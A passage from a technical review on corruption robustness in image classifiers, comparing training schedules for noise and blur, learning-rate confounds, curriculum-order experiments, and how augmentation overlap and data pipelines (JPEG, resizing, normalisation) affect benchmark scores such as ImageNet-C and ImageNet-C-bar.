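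A simpler explanation is that a modest share of noisy images reduces overfitting, as other augmentations do, while too large a share leaves the network less time to learn from clean ones. This would explain the results for both $f$ and $P$ without invoking minima. If it is right, mixing the same share of noisy images into every batch should work about as well as alternating epochs, but none of the seven schedules that Wiemann and colleagues compare mixes images this way.

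## Does the order matter, or only the amount of corruption seen?

Advocates of rising schedules and advocates of falling schedules agree that the order in which a network trains on mild and strong corruption affects what it learns. A sceptic could reply that the same corrupted images would produce the same robustness in any order. Most published comparisons cannot settle this because they change both the order and the amount of corruption seen.

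### An equal-exposure test

In an equal-exposure test, researchers train several networks on the same corrupted pictures and change only the order. Before training, they prepare one corrupted version of each picture for every epoch, fixing the corruption type, severity and random noise pattern. Each schedule uses these same versions in a different order. The architecture, initial weights, other augmentations and number of updates stay the same.

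Suppose training lasts 100 epochs and uses each of the five severities for 20 of them.

| Schedule | Epochs 1–20 | 21–40 | 41–60 | 61–80 | 81–100 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Falling | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 3 |

In the mixed schedule, the researcher shuffles each picture's 100 versions, so every picture still appears 20 times at each severity. Each picture's exposure is 300 in all three cases.

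Reusing the same corrupted images also avoids disputes over how to measure exposure, because exposure is then equal by any measure. The choice of measure matters for Kireev and colleagues' two noise schemes for CIFAR-10, for example, which had the same average $\sigma$ but different average $\sigma^2$.

If the three networks were equally robust, the sceptic would be right, at least for that training protocol. A difference would be harder to interpret, because changing the order also changes the learning rate at each severity and which severity comes last.

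### Order and learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and it usually shrinks during training. Under the common cosine schedule, it starts at $\eta_0$ and falls to zero:

$$\eta(t)=\frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right).$$

The share of the total step size that falls between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

$$\frac{\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\eta(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T\eta(t)\,dt}=\frac{t_2-t_1}{T}+\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\frac{\pi t_2}{T}-\sin\frac{\pi t_1}{T}\right).$$

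For the five fifths of training, this gives 38.7%, 31.6%, 20.0%, 8.4% and 1.3%. Weighting each severity by its share gives a mean for the rising schedule of

$$0.387\times1+0.316\times2+0.200\times3+0.084\times4+0.013\times5\approx2.0.$$

The same calculation gives 4.0 for the falling schedule and 3.0 for the mixed one. Severity 5 gets 38.7% of the total step size in the falling schedule but only 1.3% in the rising one, a thirtyfold difference. A smooth linear ramp between zero and $s_{\max}$ has the same problem:

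$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T s_{\max}\frac{t}{T}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)dt=s_{\max}\left(\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2}\right)\approx0.30\,s_{\max}.$$

The falling version has a weighted mean of about $0.70\,s_{\max}$, so order is confounded with learning rate. If a falling schedule made a network more robust than a rising one, the reason could be the larger steps on strongly corrupted images.

Step size affects robustness. In Wiemann and colleagues' runs with Gaussian noise, the average corruption error ranged from 43.5% to 47.5% when only the scaling of the noisy updates changed.

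However, the step-weighted mean does not predict how much robustness a network will retain. In Yoshihara and colleagues' falling schedule, blur decreased from $\sigma=4$ to zero while the learning rate dropped tenfold every 20 epochs. The first 20 epochs, at $\sigma=4$ and 3, therefore accounted for 90% of the total step size. The schedule's step-weighted mean blur was about 3.3, against 2.0 for the network trained with half its images blurred throughout. Yet the network trained on the falling schedule was hardly better on blurred images than one trained only on sharp ones.

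The last 20 epochs, which used only sharp images, accounted for less than 1% of the total step size. Either small late steps can undo much of what the network learned from blurred images, or most of the robustness was lost earlier, as the blur weakened. Yoshihara and colleagues repeated the schedule of decreasing blur with other initial learning rates and with runs of up to 120 epochs, and no setting did significantly better. But they kept the tenfold drops in learning rate in every run, so they did not test a constant learning rate.

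A constant learning rate would remove the confound, but it often gives a less accurate network. A compromise is to hold the rate constant while the severities follow their different orders, then reduce it during a short final phase in which every network trains on the same mix of severities.

### The Visual Acuity Curriculum against its alternatives

Raj and Gandhi trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to compare their curriculum, which reduces blur in stages and keeps replaying earlier blur widths, with six alternatives. The exposures in the table were calculated from the schedules by summing $\sigma$ over epochs, assuming that the linear version used the same replay rule.

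| Training | Exposure | Clean error | Average corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Acuity Curriculum | 104 | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| Linear, 20 epochs each at $\sigma=2$ and 1 | 118 | 7.07% | 17.99% |
| $\sigma=2$, share of blurred images falls gradually | not stated | 6.33% | 20.28% |
| $\sigma=2$ on 20% of images throughout | 80 | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| $\sigma=2$ on all images throughout | 400 | 67.67% | 68.16% |
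| 20 epochs at $\sigma=2$, then sharp, no replay | 40 | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| Inverse order | 296 or 347 | 14.95% | 35.98% |

The inverse order, in which blur rises during training, has twice the curriculum's corruption error, but too much blur could explain this without any effect of order. Raj and Gandhi gave the inverse schedule 160 epochs at $\sigma=2$, compared with 13 in the curriculum, so its exposure is about three times as high. They conclude that blur late in training harms what the network has learned. However, applying constant blur to every image throughout training produced an even higher error of 68.16%.

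The inverse run's exposure depends on whether it used replay. Its clean error is far below that of the network trained only on blurred images, which suggests that replay kept some sharp images in the last stage. If so, the exposure is 296 instead of 347.

A fairer reversal would have 160 sharp epochs, then 27 at $\sigma=1$ and 13 at $\sigma=2$. The replay rule would still make the comparison unequal. It can only repeat widths that training has already used, so reversing the list would cut the exposure from 104 to about 7. To match the exposure, the researcher would have to record the blurred images from the original run and present them in reverse order.

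The curriculum's lead over blurring 20% of images throughout training is only 0.44 points. Raj and Gandhi take this lead as a sign that the blurred start helps, but they report two corruption errors for the same method, network and dataset, 17.58% (the figure above) and 18.78% (a mean over three runs). These differ by 1.20 points, nearly three times the lead. Their two figures for conventional training, 24.60% and 25.03%, differ by about as much as the lead.

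The curriculum also blurs about 36% of the images it presents, compared with 20% for the constant mixture. Lengthening the blurred phase lowered the corruption error in the paper's other runs, so the extra blur may explain some of the curriculum's small lead, if the lead is real.

The abrupt switch gives the strangest result. Forgetting blurred images cannot by itself explain a clean error of 20.21%. The corruption error is also only 3.3 points higher than the clean error, while the gap after conventional training is about 19 points. Someone should repeat this run before anyone treats it as evidence for replay.

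Gradually reducing the share of blurred images gave a corruption error 2.3 points higher than keeping the share at 20%. This gap is large enough to take more seriously, and it fits the idea that blur late in training matters. But the shares used at each point are not available, so a difference in the total number of blurred images could also explain the gap.

### Seven noise schedules on CIFAR-100

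Wiemann and colleagues compared interleaved noise with six other schedules. The interleaved schedule repeated a cycle of ten clean epochs and five with heavy impulse noise, as in their single runs on CIFAR-100. By their formula, a 100-epoch run includes 30 noisy epochs.

| Schedule | Noisy epochs | Last images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0 | Clean |
| Noise only | 100 | Noisy |
| Curriculum (clean, then noisy) | Depends on the switch | Noisy |
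| Anti-curriculum (noisy, then clean) | Depends on the switch | Clean |
| Monotonic decay | Noise weakens over time | Clean or nearly clean |
| Golden-sample (hardest examples first) | Not stated | Easier images |
| Interleaved | 30 | Clean |

The switch points appear only in a graph. If the curriculum and anti-curriculum both switch halfway, they have equal exposure, with 50 noisy epochs each. A linear decay from the same peak to zero would give the same total exposure. None of the three would match the interleaved schedule, which has 30 noisy epochs at the same strength. The clean-only and noise-only runs cannot match any other schedule in the table.

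Wiemann and colleagues report that the anti-curriculum lost its robustness late in training, while the curriculum failed to reach good accuracy on clean images. (Their introduction swaps the two failures.) In both cases the network did badly on the kind of image missing from its last phase. If the two schedules do switch halfway, this is good evidence that order matters even when the amount of corruption seen is the same, and that it matters because of the images seen last.

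They also report that interleaving had the highest final accuracy on both clean and noisy images. However, its lead over noise-only training on noisy images depended on stopping in a noisy phase, and under the formula the last ten epochs are clean. A user may therefore not get both benefits in the same network.

The seven-schedule comparison is reported only as accuracy curves, without a table. None of its schedules mixes clean and noisy images within a batch, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit comes from alternating itself and how much from never training for long without either kind of image.

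### Losing the coarsest images

Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) give a clearer view of the last phase in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*. They trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Training had five stages of 100 epochs, starting with images that retained only the coarsest patterns and ending with unfiltered ones. Each epoch used only 19,200 images, so the whole run amounted to about eight passes through the dataset.

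In the gradual version, each stage used only one level of detail. In the mixed version, half the images in each new stage came from the new level and the other half from all earlier levels, so the last stage had 12.5% of its images at each of the four filtered levels. Both versions introduced the levels in the same order.

The gradually trained network learned to classify the coarsest images during the first stage, but its accuracy on them dropped to 0% immediately after the switch to finer ones. The mixed version reached 32% on the coarsest images. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on unfiltered images, at 51% compared with 60% for a network trained only on them.

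The comparison between versions is unequal because retaining the earlier images roughly doubled the exposure to the coarsest level. The drop within the gradual run is better evidence. The network could classify the coarsest images at epoch 100 but not soon afterwards, and total exposure cannot explain this because it never decreases. The learning rate cannot explain it either, since it stayed at its initial value until epoch 400. The change in the training images is the obvious cause.

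*Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* also concludes from these results that the benefit lasted only as long as blurred images remained in training.

### Easy-first, hard-first and random order

The largest test of training order used uncorrupted images and varied which ones the network trained on. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 networks. They ranked CIFAR images by how reliably networks trained without them classified them correctly. A pacing function $g(t)$ set how many of the $N$ images were available at time $t$, and the order was easiest first, hardest first or random.

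The random order is a useful control because it starts with a small set of images and adds more at the same rate as the other two orders, but without regard to difficulty. If easiest-first training beats ordinary training but does no better than the random order, the gain comes from the changing size of the training set.

For each order, Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with a ResNet-50, running each three times. Many of them beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 should do so by luck alone. They therefore also ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group as the baseline. No order gave a statistically significant improvement over it. On CIFAR-10, the best mean accuracy came from a random order.

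The experiment does not equalise how often each image appears. Under one of its pacing functions, the network trains on a fifth of the images for the first 80% of the run, then on all of them. That fifth, which is the easiest or the hardest depending on the order, supplies 84% of the training examples, counting repeats. A gain from either order could therefore have come from repetition as much as from timing, but neither order produced a gain in runs of ordinary length.

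Short runs gave different results. Easiest-first training beat ordinary training at both 1,760 updates (about five epochs) and 352 updates (about one epoch), but hardest-first training did not. At 352 updates, even random order helped. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' results on denoised images, where the advantage of a clean start shrank as training got longer.

Easiest-first order also helped when Wu and colleagues gave between 20% and 80% of the CIFAR-100 images wrong labels. At 20% and 60%, however, the best pacing functions never used the wrongly labelled images. Corrupted images with correct labels can't be left out in the same way, because the network has to learn from them to become robust.

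Order may have made so little difference partly because networks tend to learn images in an order of their own. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues recorded when networks began to classify each image correctly and reliably, under 142 combinations of architecture and training method. Similar architectures learned the images in much the same order, even when training presented the images at random. Training on the hardest images first changed that order but did not improve the final accuracy.

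These results cover only clean accuracy, and the framework explicitly excludes changes to the images, such as a gradual increase in resolution. The results are some evidence against a large benefit from easy-to-hard ordering in long runs, but they do not test whether corruption severity should rise or fall during training.

Evidence from language models is mixed. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), which trained language models to design neural networks, random ordering matched the best score of a planned curriculum at most steps. Random ordering was less stable, however, and after one epoch all fifteen designs it produced failed, which never happened with the planned order. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which trained language models on pairs of better and worse answers, found a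 clearer effect. Training in nine stages filled at random scored 8.08, slightly below ordinary training at 8.15, while ordering the stages by one measure of difficulty raised the score to 8.28. Neither experiment involves images or corruption, but the first suggests that order can affect the reliability of training even when it does not change the best result.

### Robustness that fades during clean training

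Robustness can change during training even if the network is never trained on corrupted images. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared how networks trained on clean images responded internally to clean and corrupted versions of the same picture. In the shallow layers (those nearest the input), the two responses were most similar early in training and then became less similar. In deeper layers, similarity did not decline steadily.

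Two methods preserve the early state of the shallow layers. One freezes these layers early in training while the deeper layers continue to learn. The other saves their weights at an early epoch, restores them later and then trains them at a very low learning rate. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 39.2% with ordinary training, 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with restored weights. Neither method uses any corrupted images, so the gain of three to four points cannot come from seeing corrupted images in training.

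The gain can come with lower clean accuracy. When Yang and colleagues combined their methods with AutoAugment, each method lowered it from 76.4% to 74.3%.

Their explanation is that the shallow layers develop robust features early and then lose them as training fits finer details of the clean images. One of their checks makes this less certain. When they varied the freezing point between epoch 0 and epoch 40 for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, robustness declined slightly with later freezing. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers with their random initial weights. If that works at least as well as freezing after several epochs, the benefit may come from preventing the shallow layers from specialising rather than from anything they learned early.

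On either account, long training on clean images makes the shallow layers more sensitive to corruption. A model trained on a falling schedule may therefore lose its early robustness if it finishes on clean images alone. This gives some support to keeping corrupted images until the end, although Yang and colleagues did not test any severity schedule.

### Separating the order from the last phase

The best equal-exposure comparison is Katzhendler and Weinshall's experiment with faces, in which mixing blurred and sharp images worked better than starting with blurred ones. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* describes blurred-first training as the best of several orders for recognising faces across blur levels, but it relies on an earlier experiment, which Katzhendler and Weinshall replicated and extended by adding mixed training. For objects,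 Yoshihara and colleagues came close to equal exposure, and mixing again did much better on blurred images than starting with them.

So order can matter when networks see the same or nearly the same amount of corruption. In these cases, mixing blurred and sharp images works better than starting with blurred ones, most likely because the mixture still includes blurred images at the end. The amount of corruption matters too, since a network trained only on strongly blurred images does badly on almost everything. There is very little evidence that the order of earlier epochs has a lasting effect of its own in long runs, apart from the damage that prolonged early blur can do. No comparison of rising and falling severities here has both exactly matched exposure and the same final phase.

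Comparing two orders of the five severities would help isolate the effect of the last phase. Under the cosine schedule, the orders 4, 2, 3, 1, 5 and 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 have nearly equal step-weighted mean severities, 2.93 and 3.07. Both use the same images, but the first order ends with the strongest corruption and the second with the mildest. If the network trained in the first order did better on strongly corrupted images and the other did better on mildly corrupted ones, the last phase would be the most likely cause. To test the effect of the earlier order, a researcher could train one network with rising severity and another with falling severity, then give both the same mixed phase at the end.

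## How training augmentations and data pipelines change benchmark scores

Severity schedules differ in when a network trains on corrupted images, but the network's score also depends on which corruptions are used and how the training and test images are prepared. On one view, a corruption score mostly reflects how closely the training images resemble the test images, and a high score may be a poor predictor of performance on corruptions outside the benchmark.

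### Measuring the similarity of augmentations and corruptions

Researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of training so that the benchmark measures robustness to corruptions the network has not seen. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) argues that this is not enough, because two different operations can produce similar images. For example, AugMix-style training overlays copies of an image that are shifted sideways, and the result looks much like motion blur. Networks trained with such geometric transformations did far better on motion blur than a conventional network, even though none had trained on blur. Training with colour transformations gave no gain.

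To measure similarity, they use a conventionally trained Wide ResNet and take the output of its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, as a description of picture $x$. A transformation $t$ is then described by the average change it makes to this output:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two transformations count as similar if these averages are close, however different the operations behind them.

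An augmentation method can produce a huge number of transformations. The minimal sample distance takes a large sample $A$ of them and finds the one closest to the average of the test corruption $c$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

Mintun and colleagues chose the closest transformation over the average one because a few training images similar to a corruption are often enough to lower the error on it. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues likewise found that corrupting 10% of the images gave most of the benefit.

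They then built 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine basic transformations, and compared each scheme's distance to a corruption with the error on that corruption of a network trained with the scheme. The rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 when the two orderings agree exactly, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. It was highest for impulse noise (0.90) and weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

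The correlation could have other causes, but Mintun and colleagues also varied the similarity directly. They sampled 100,000 AugMix transformations, ranked them by distance to the test corruptions and trained networks on fixed subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest transformations was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, but only by about one percentage point. Networks trained on the most distant ones did about five points worse.

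### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, along with a CIFAR-10 version, to test this:

1. Write 30 new corruptions, based on image filters and noise patterns available online, at ten severities each.
2. Assemble 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions at five severities. Keep the average error of a conventional network within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, so that no candidate is harder overall.
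3. Measure each candidate's distance from ImageNet-C, using the distance from each new corruption to its nearest counterpart there.
4. Choose the ten corruptions that contribute most to this distance on average.

The ten corruptions include checkerboard patterns, concentric waves, sparkles and several kinds of smooth or patterned noise. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they did not pick them to make particular methods fail.

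The table gives error percentages for ResNet-50s trained with several augmentations, and the gains are reductions in error from the first row. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of each image, Stylized-ImageNet renders images in other visual styles, and DeepAugment distorts them by altering the inner workings of an image-processing network. The adversarial noise comes from a variant of Rusak and colleagues' noise-generating network.

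| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
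| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps about three fifths of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. On the CIFAR-10 version, AugMix's error rises from 11.1% on the original corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones, and Patch Gaussian's rises from 17.0% to 23.8%. On one of the new corruptions, a colour fringing that some lenses produce, Patch Gaussian makes the network worse, with an error of 59.5% compared with 42.9% for default augmentation.

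Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. The networks' errors on ImageNet-C-bar ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C, which suggests that ImageNet-C-bar is not harder for every good network.

Another possible reason for the drop is that researchers, who developed most of these augmentations with ImageNet-C in mind, kept whatever scored well on it. AutoAugment, whose search optimized for clean accuracy, lost the least. But such selection cannot explain the results for the 512 schemes, because nobody had tuned those to the benchmark. Both effects probably contribute.

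Ten corruptions are also too few for a stable ranking. Blue noise, which scatters dark pixels over the picture, looks like impulse noise, though the two are far apart by the feature measure. Every augmentation helped with blue noise. With blue noise and the checkerboard excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for default augmentation. AugMix still does better, at 54.3%.

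### Whether robustness carries over to other corruptions

Researchers have disagreed about whether training on one corruption helps with others. Rusak and colleagues report that *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) found no general robustness to unseen corruptions in ImageNet classifiers trained on a fixed set of corruptions. They reply that the noise used in that study was far stronger than the noise they used. Their own noise-trained ResNet-50 gained about five points of accuracy on the 12 test corruptions other than noise.

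Accuracy improved unevenly across corruption types. It rose by 11 points on frosted-glass blur, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur, which together account for about two thirds of the total gain. Accuracy did not improve on brightness or contrast, and it fell by two points on fog.

Training with adversarial noise shows the same pattern on ImageNet-C-bar. Compared with default augmentation, it lowered the error by 33 points on blue noise, 15 on single-frequency noise and 8 on concentric waves, but raised it by an average of 2.6 points on the other seven corruptions. The comparison is slightly inexact because Mintun and colleagues used Rusak and colleagues' published network, which was trained with different settings.

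Training with tuned noise does help with corruptions that are not noise, as Rusak and colleagues say, but only with some of them. Their disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues may also come from the training method, because Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and got worse results when they trained from random weights with Gaussian noise.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues use frequency to explain which corruptions a training augmentation helps with. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. Most of a natural image's strength is in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the noise hides fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns.

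This helps when a corruption damages fine detail, as noise, pixelation and many blurs do. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the broad patterns, so the same network may do worse on them. To quantify this, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean picture $X$ from the corrupted one $C(X)$, apply a filter $H$ that keeps only high frequencies, and compute

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

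The higher this fraction, the more noise training tended to help.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10-C. The network in the third column was trained and tested only on low-frequency versions of its images. For each test in the last column, Yin and colleagues trained a separate network on all the other corruptions at the same severity.

| Test corruption | Conventional | Gaussian noise | Low frequencies only | All other corruptions |
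|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 93.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 94.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 90.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 90.2 |

The network limited to low frequencies improved and worsened on the same corruptions as the noise-trained network, even though it never trained on corrupted images. This strongly supports the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues also added noise to only the lowest frequencies of the test images, and the conventional network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

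Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on some corruptions. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet-C, and it was 4.6% accurate on fog and 9.3% on contrast, compared with 49.1% and 42.8% for a conventionally trained one.

The frequency explanation has limits, though. When Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. If frequency were all that mattered, accuracy should have risen. The researchers suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because natural images hold so much of their information there.

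The last column of the table also fits the similarity view. Accuracy on shot noise rose by 26 points after training on all the other corruptions, which included the similar impulse and speckle noise. Accuracy on fog rose by only 0.6 points after training on all the others, none of which closely resembles fog except perhaps contrast.

### Degrees of overlap between training and test

Overlap is greatest when researchers train on corruptions that are in the test. In *Enhanced Robustness in Image Classification through DistortionMix*, Fadhilah, Warsito and Faridah (2026) fine-tuned 17 networks on CIFAR-10. Their method changes the contrast of 10% of the images, adds Gaussian noise to another 10% and impulse noise to a further 10%, and leaves the other 70% unaltered. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, which includes all three corruptions.

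Every network improved. ResNet-18's accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 62.1% to 74.3% and DenseNet-161's from 67.6% to 80.8%, while MobileNetV3-Large gained only 1.8 points. Fadhilah and colleagues conclude that the method helps networks generalise to unseen corruptions, but an average over seen and unseen types cannot establish that. ResNet-18's average gain of 12.3 points across 19 corruption types is a total of 233 points. If accuracy on each of the four noise types in the full CIFAR-10-C rose by 50 points, those types alone would account for 200 points of that total.

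However, the overlap may be smaller than the names suggest. Fadhilah and colleagues describe adding the training noise after enlarging the 32-pixel images to their networks' input size. The test images already contain noise when they are enlarged, so each noisy pixel becomes a patch about eight pixels wide. The network therefore trains on finer noise than it is tested on. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images also rose, from 89.4% to 92.5%, so part of its gain on the benchmark may come from better training in general. The scores show that the method works on this benchmark, but not how well it would work on an unfamiliar corruption.

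Raj and Gandhi's Gaussian-blur training overlaps less with the test. Better scores on the four other kinds of blur in their test show only that robustness carries over from one kind of blur to others. Their gains on noise, snow and frost are more informative. Blur removes high frequencies, so a network trained on it should also come to rely on broad patterns. The losses they found on brightness and contrast would be expected under Yin and colleagues' explanation.

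Some researchers, including Rusak, Siedel, Wiemann and their colleagues, train on noise and leave the noise corruptions out of some of their scores. This can change the ranking. Across all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types, Rusak and colleagues' network trained with Gaussian noise has an accuracy of 49.4%, compared with 48.3% for AugMix. Without the noise types, AugMix leads with 50.4% to the network's 47.1%.

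Leaving out the noise types removes the most obvious overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions, but not all of it. Mintun and colleagues found that Patch Gaussian produces images close to those made by frosted-glass blur, which swaps neighbouring pixels at random. AugMix excludes operations such as contrast and brightness changes, but Rusak and colleagues point out that one operation it keeps, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks like JPEG compression. A score without the noise types is therefore better evidence of general robustness than the full average, but some of it may still come from this overlap.

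### JPEG files and corruptions applied in memory

Two tests that use the same corruption programs can give very different scores. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an Inception v3 convolutional network they had trained with Gaussian noise. On the strongest Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate when they corrupted the images in memory but only 10% accurate on the released ImageNet-C files, although the two versions of an image are hard for a person to tell apart.

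Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to the JPEG compression of the released files, which slightly changes the noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The fog and contrast figures for the released files are averages calculated from the results at each severity.

| Corruption | Conventional, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Conventional, released files | Noise-trained, released files |
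|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Noise training improves results on Gaussian noise by 27 points when the images are corrupted in memory, but by less than four on the released files. It also worsens results on fog and contrast by about six points each in memory, but these losses disappear on the released files. Someone who used only the released files would therefore underestimate the benefit of noise training and miss the trade-off.

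The network seems to have fitted the exact texture of the noise, much as Kireev and colleagues' networks fitted its strength. Noise training does not always have this effect. Rusak and colleagues also tested on the released files, and their noise-trained ResNet-50 reached 58% accuracy on Gaussian noise, compared with 29% for the conventionally trained one.

The overall averages in Ford and colleagues' results are harder to compare because the average for corruptions applied in memory omits motion blur, snow and frost, due to software problems. Noise training raised that average from 45.0% to 52.6%, and the average on the released files from 38.8% to 42.7%. CIFAR-10-C avoids the compression issue because its files store the pixel values without JPEG compression.

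Compression may not account for the whole gap either. The conventional network lost nine points on defocus blur, although a blurred picture has little fine detail for JPEG to alter. Results from other papers also suggest another cause. Yin and colleagues report that a conventionally trained ResNet-50 was 50.9% accurate over 12 corruption types applied in memory. Rusak and colleagues' figures for the same 12 types on the released files average 39.8%, although both networks are about 76% accurate on clean images. But Mintun and colleagues also applied the corruptions in memory, and their conventionally trained ResNet-50 was only 41.9% accurate over all 15 types. Most of the 11-point difference between the first two results must therefore come from something other than compression, perhaps the resizing, the version of the corruption code or the training of the networks.

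### Resizing, cropping and normalisation

None of these studies isolates the effect of resizing or crop size on corruption scores, but arithmetic shows that it could be large. Suppose we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.38, the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and then halve the image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels. The averaging halves the standard deviation to 0.19, almost the same as the 0.18 used at severity 3.

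Cropping can magnify noise and blur. Training programs often cut out a random part of a picture and enlarge it to the full input size. If the program adds the noise or blur before this step, a crop of half the width and height doubles the size of the noise grain and the width of the blur. If it adds them afterwards, both stay as specified. The same severity schedule can therefore produce quite different training images in two pipelines.

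The position of normalisation matters in a similar way. Networks usually receive each colour value after the program has subtracted a mean $\mu$ and divided by a standard deviation $s$. For noise of strength $\sigma$ added before this step,

$$\frac{x+\sigma\varepsilon-\mu}{s}=\frac{x-\mu}{s}+\frac{\sigma}{s}\,\varepsilon.$$

Rusak and colleagues add noise with $\sigma=0.5$ before normalising. Since $s$ is about 0.23, the noise has a strength of about 2.2 in the normalised image. A researcher who copied the value 0.5 but added the noise after normalising would use less than a quarter of the intended strength, or about 0.11 on the original scale. They also clip the noisy pixels to between 0 and 1, which is the valid range only before normalisation.

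### Fixed or fresh noise

A training pipeline can add noise to each image once and reuse the noisy copy, or draw new noise every time the image appears. With a fixed copy, the network could learn to recognise its particular noise pattern. Fadhilah et al. and Ford et al. both draw new distortions in every epoch, but neither group compares this with fixed noise.

Training with fresh noise does not fully prevent overfitting. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding new Gaussian noise of strength 0.15 to every batch. With noise added, the network correctly classified 99.9% of the training images and 77.5% of the test images. The noise was new in both cases, so the network must have memorised the training images themselves.

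Mintun and colleagues found that training with a random subset of about 1,000 AugMix transformations gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10-C as training with the roughly five million that a full run would normally use. This is indirect evidence of how much variety a network needs. Each picture could still get a different one of the 1,000 transformations in each epoch, so the result does not show that a single fixed copy per picture would be enough.

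### Test sets for new kinds of training data

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting corruption types the way researchers already split images, with some for training, some for tuning and a dissimilar set for the final test. They think Hendrycks and Dietterich's four held-out types are too similar to the main 15 to be used for tuning. Speckle noise, for example, closely resembles the three noise types in the test.

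Huge collections of web images already contain blurred, dark and heavily compressed photographs, so it is difficult to keep the test corruptions out of training for networks that use them. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark intended for these networks, with public images and evaluation code.

Of the five networks that Mintun and colleagues tested without special augmentation, the one pretrained on a very large set of loosely labelled photographs had the lowest error on both ImageNet-C (38.1%) and ImageNet-C-bar (39.2%). The two errors are nearly the same, so its robustness was not confined to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. But this network was also larger than the ResNet-50s in the main comparison, so its result does not separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

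## Convolutional networks and transformers under shared and separate training recipes

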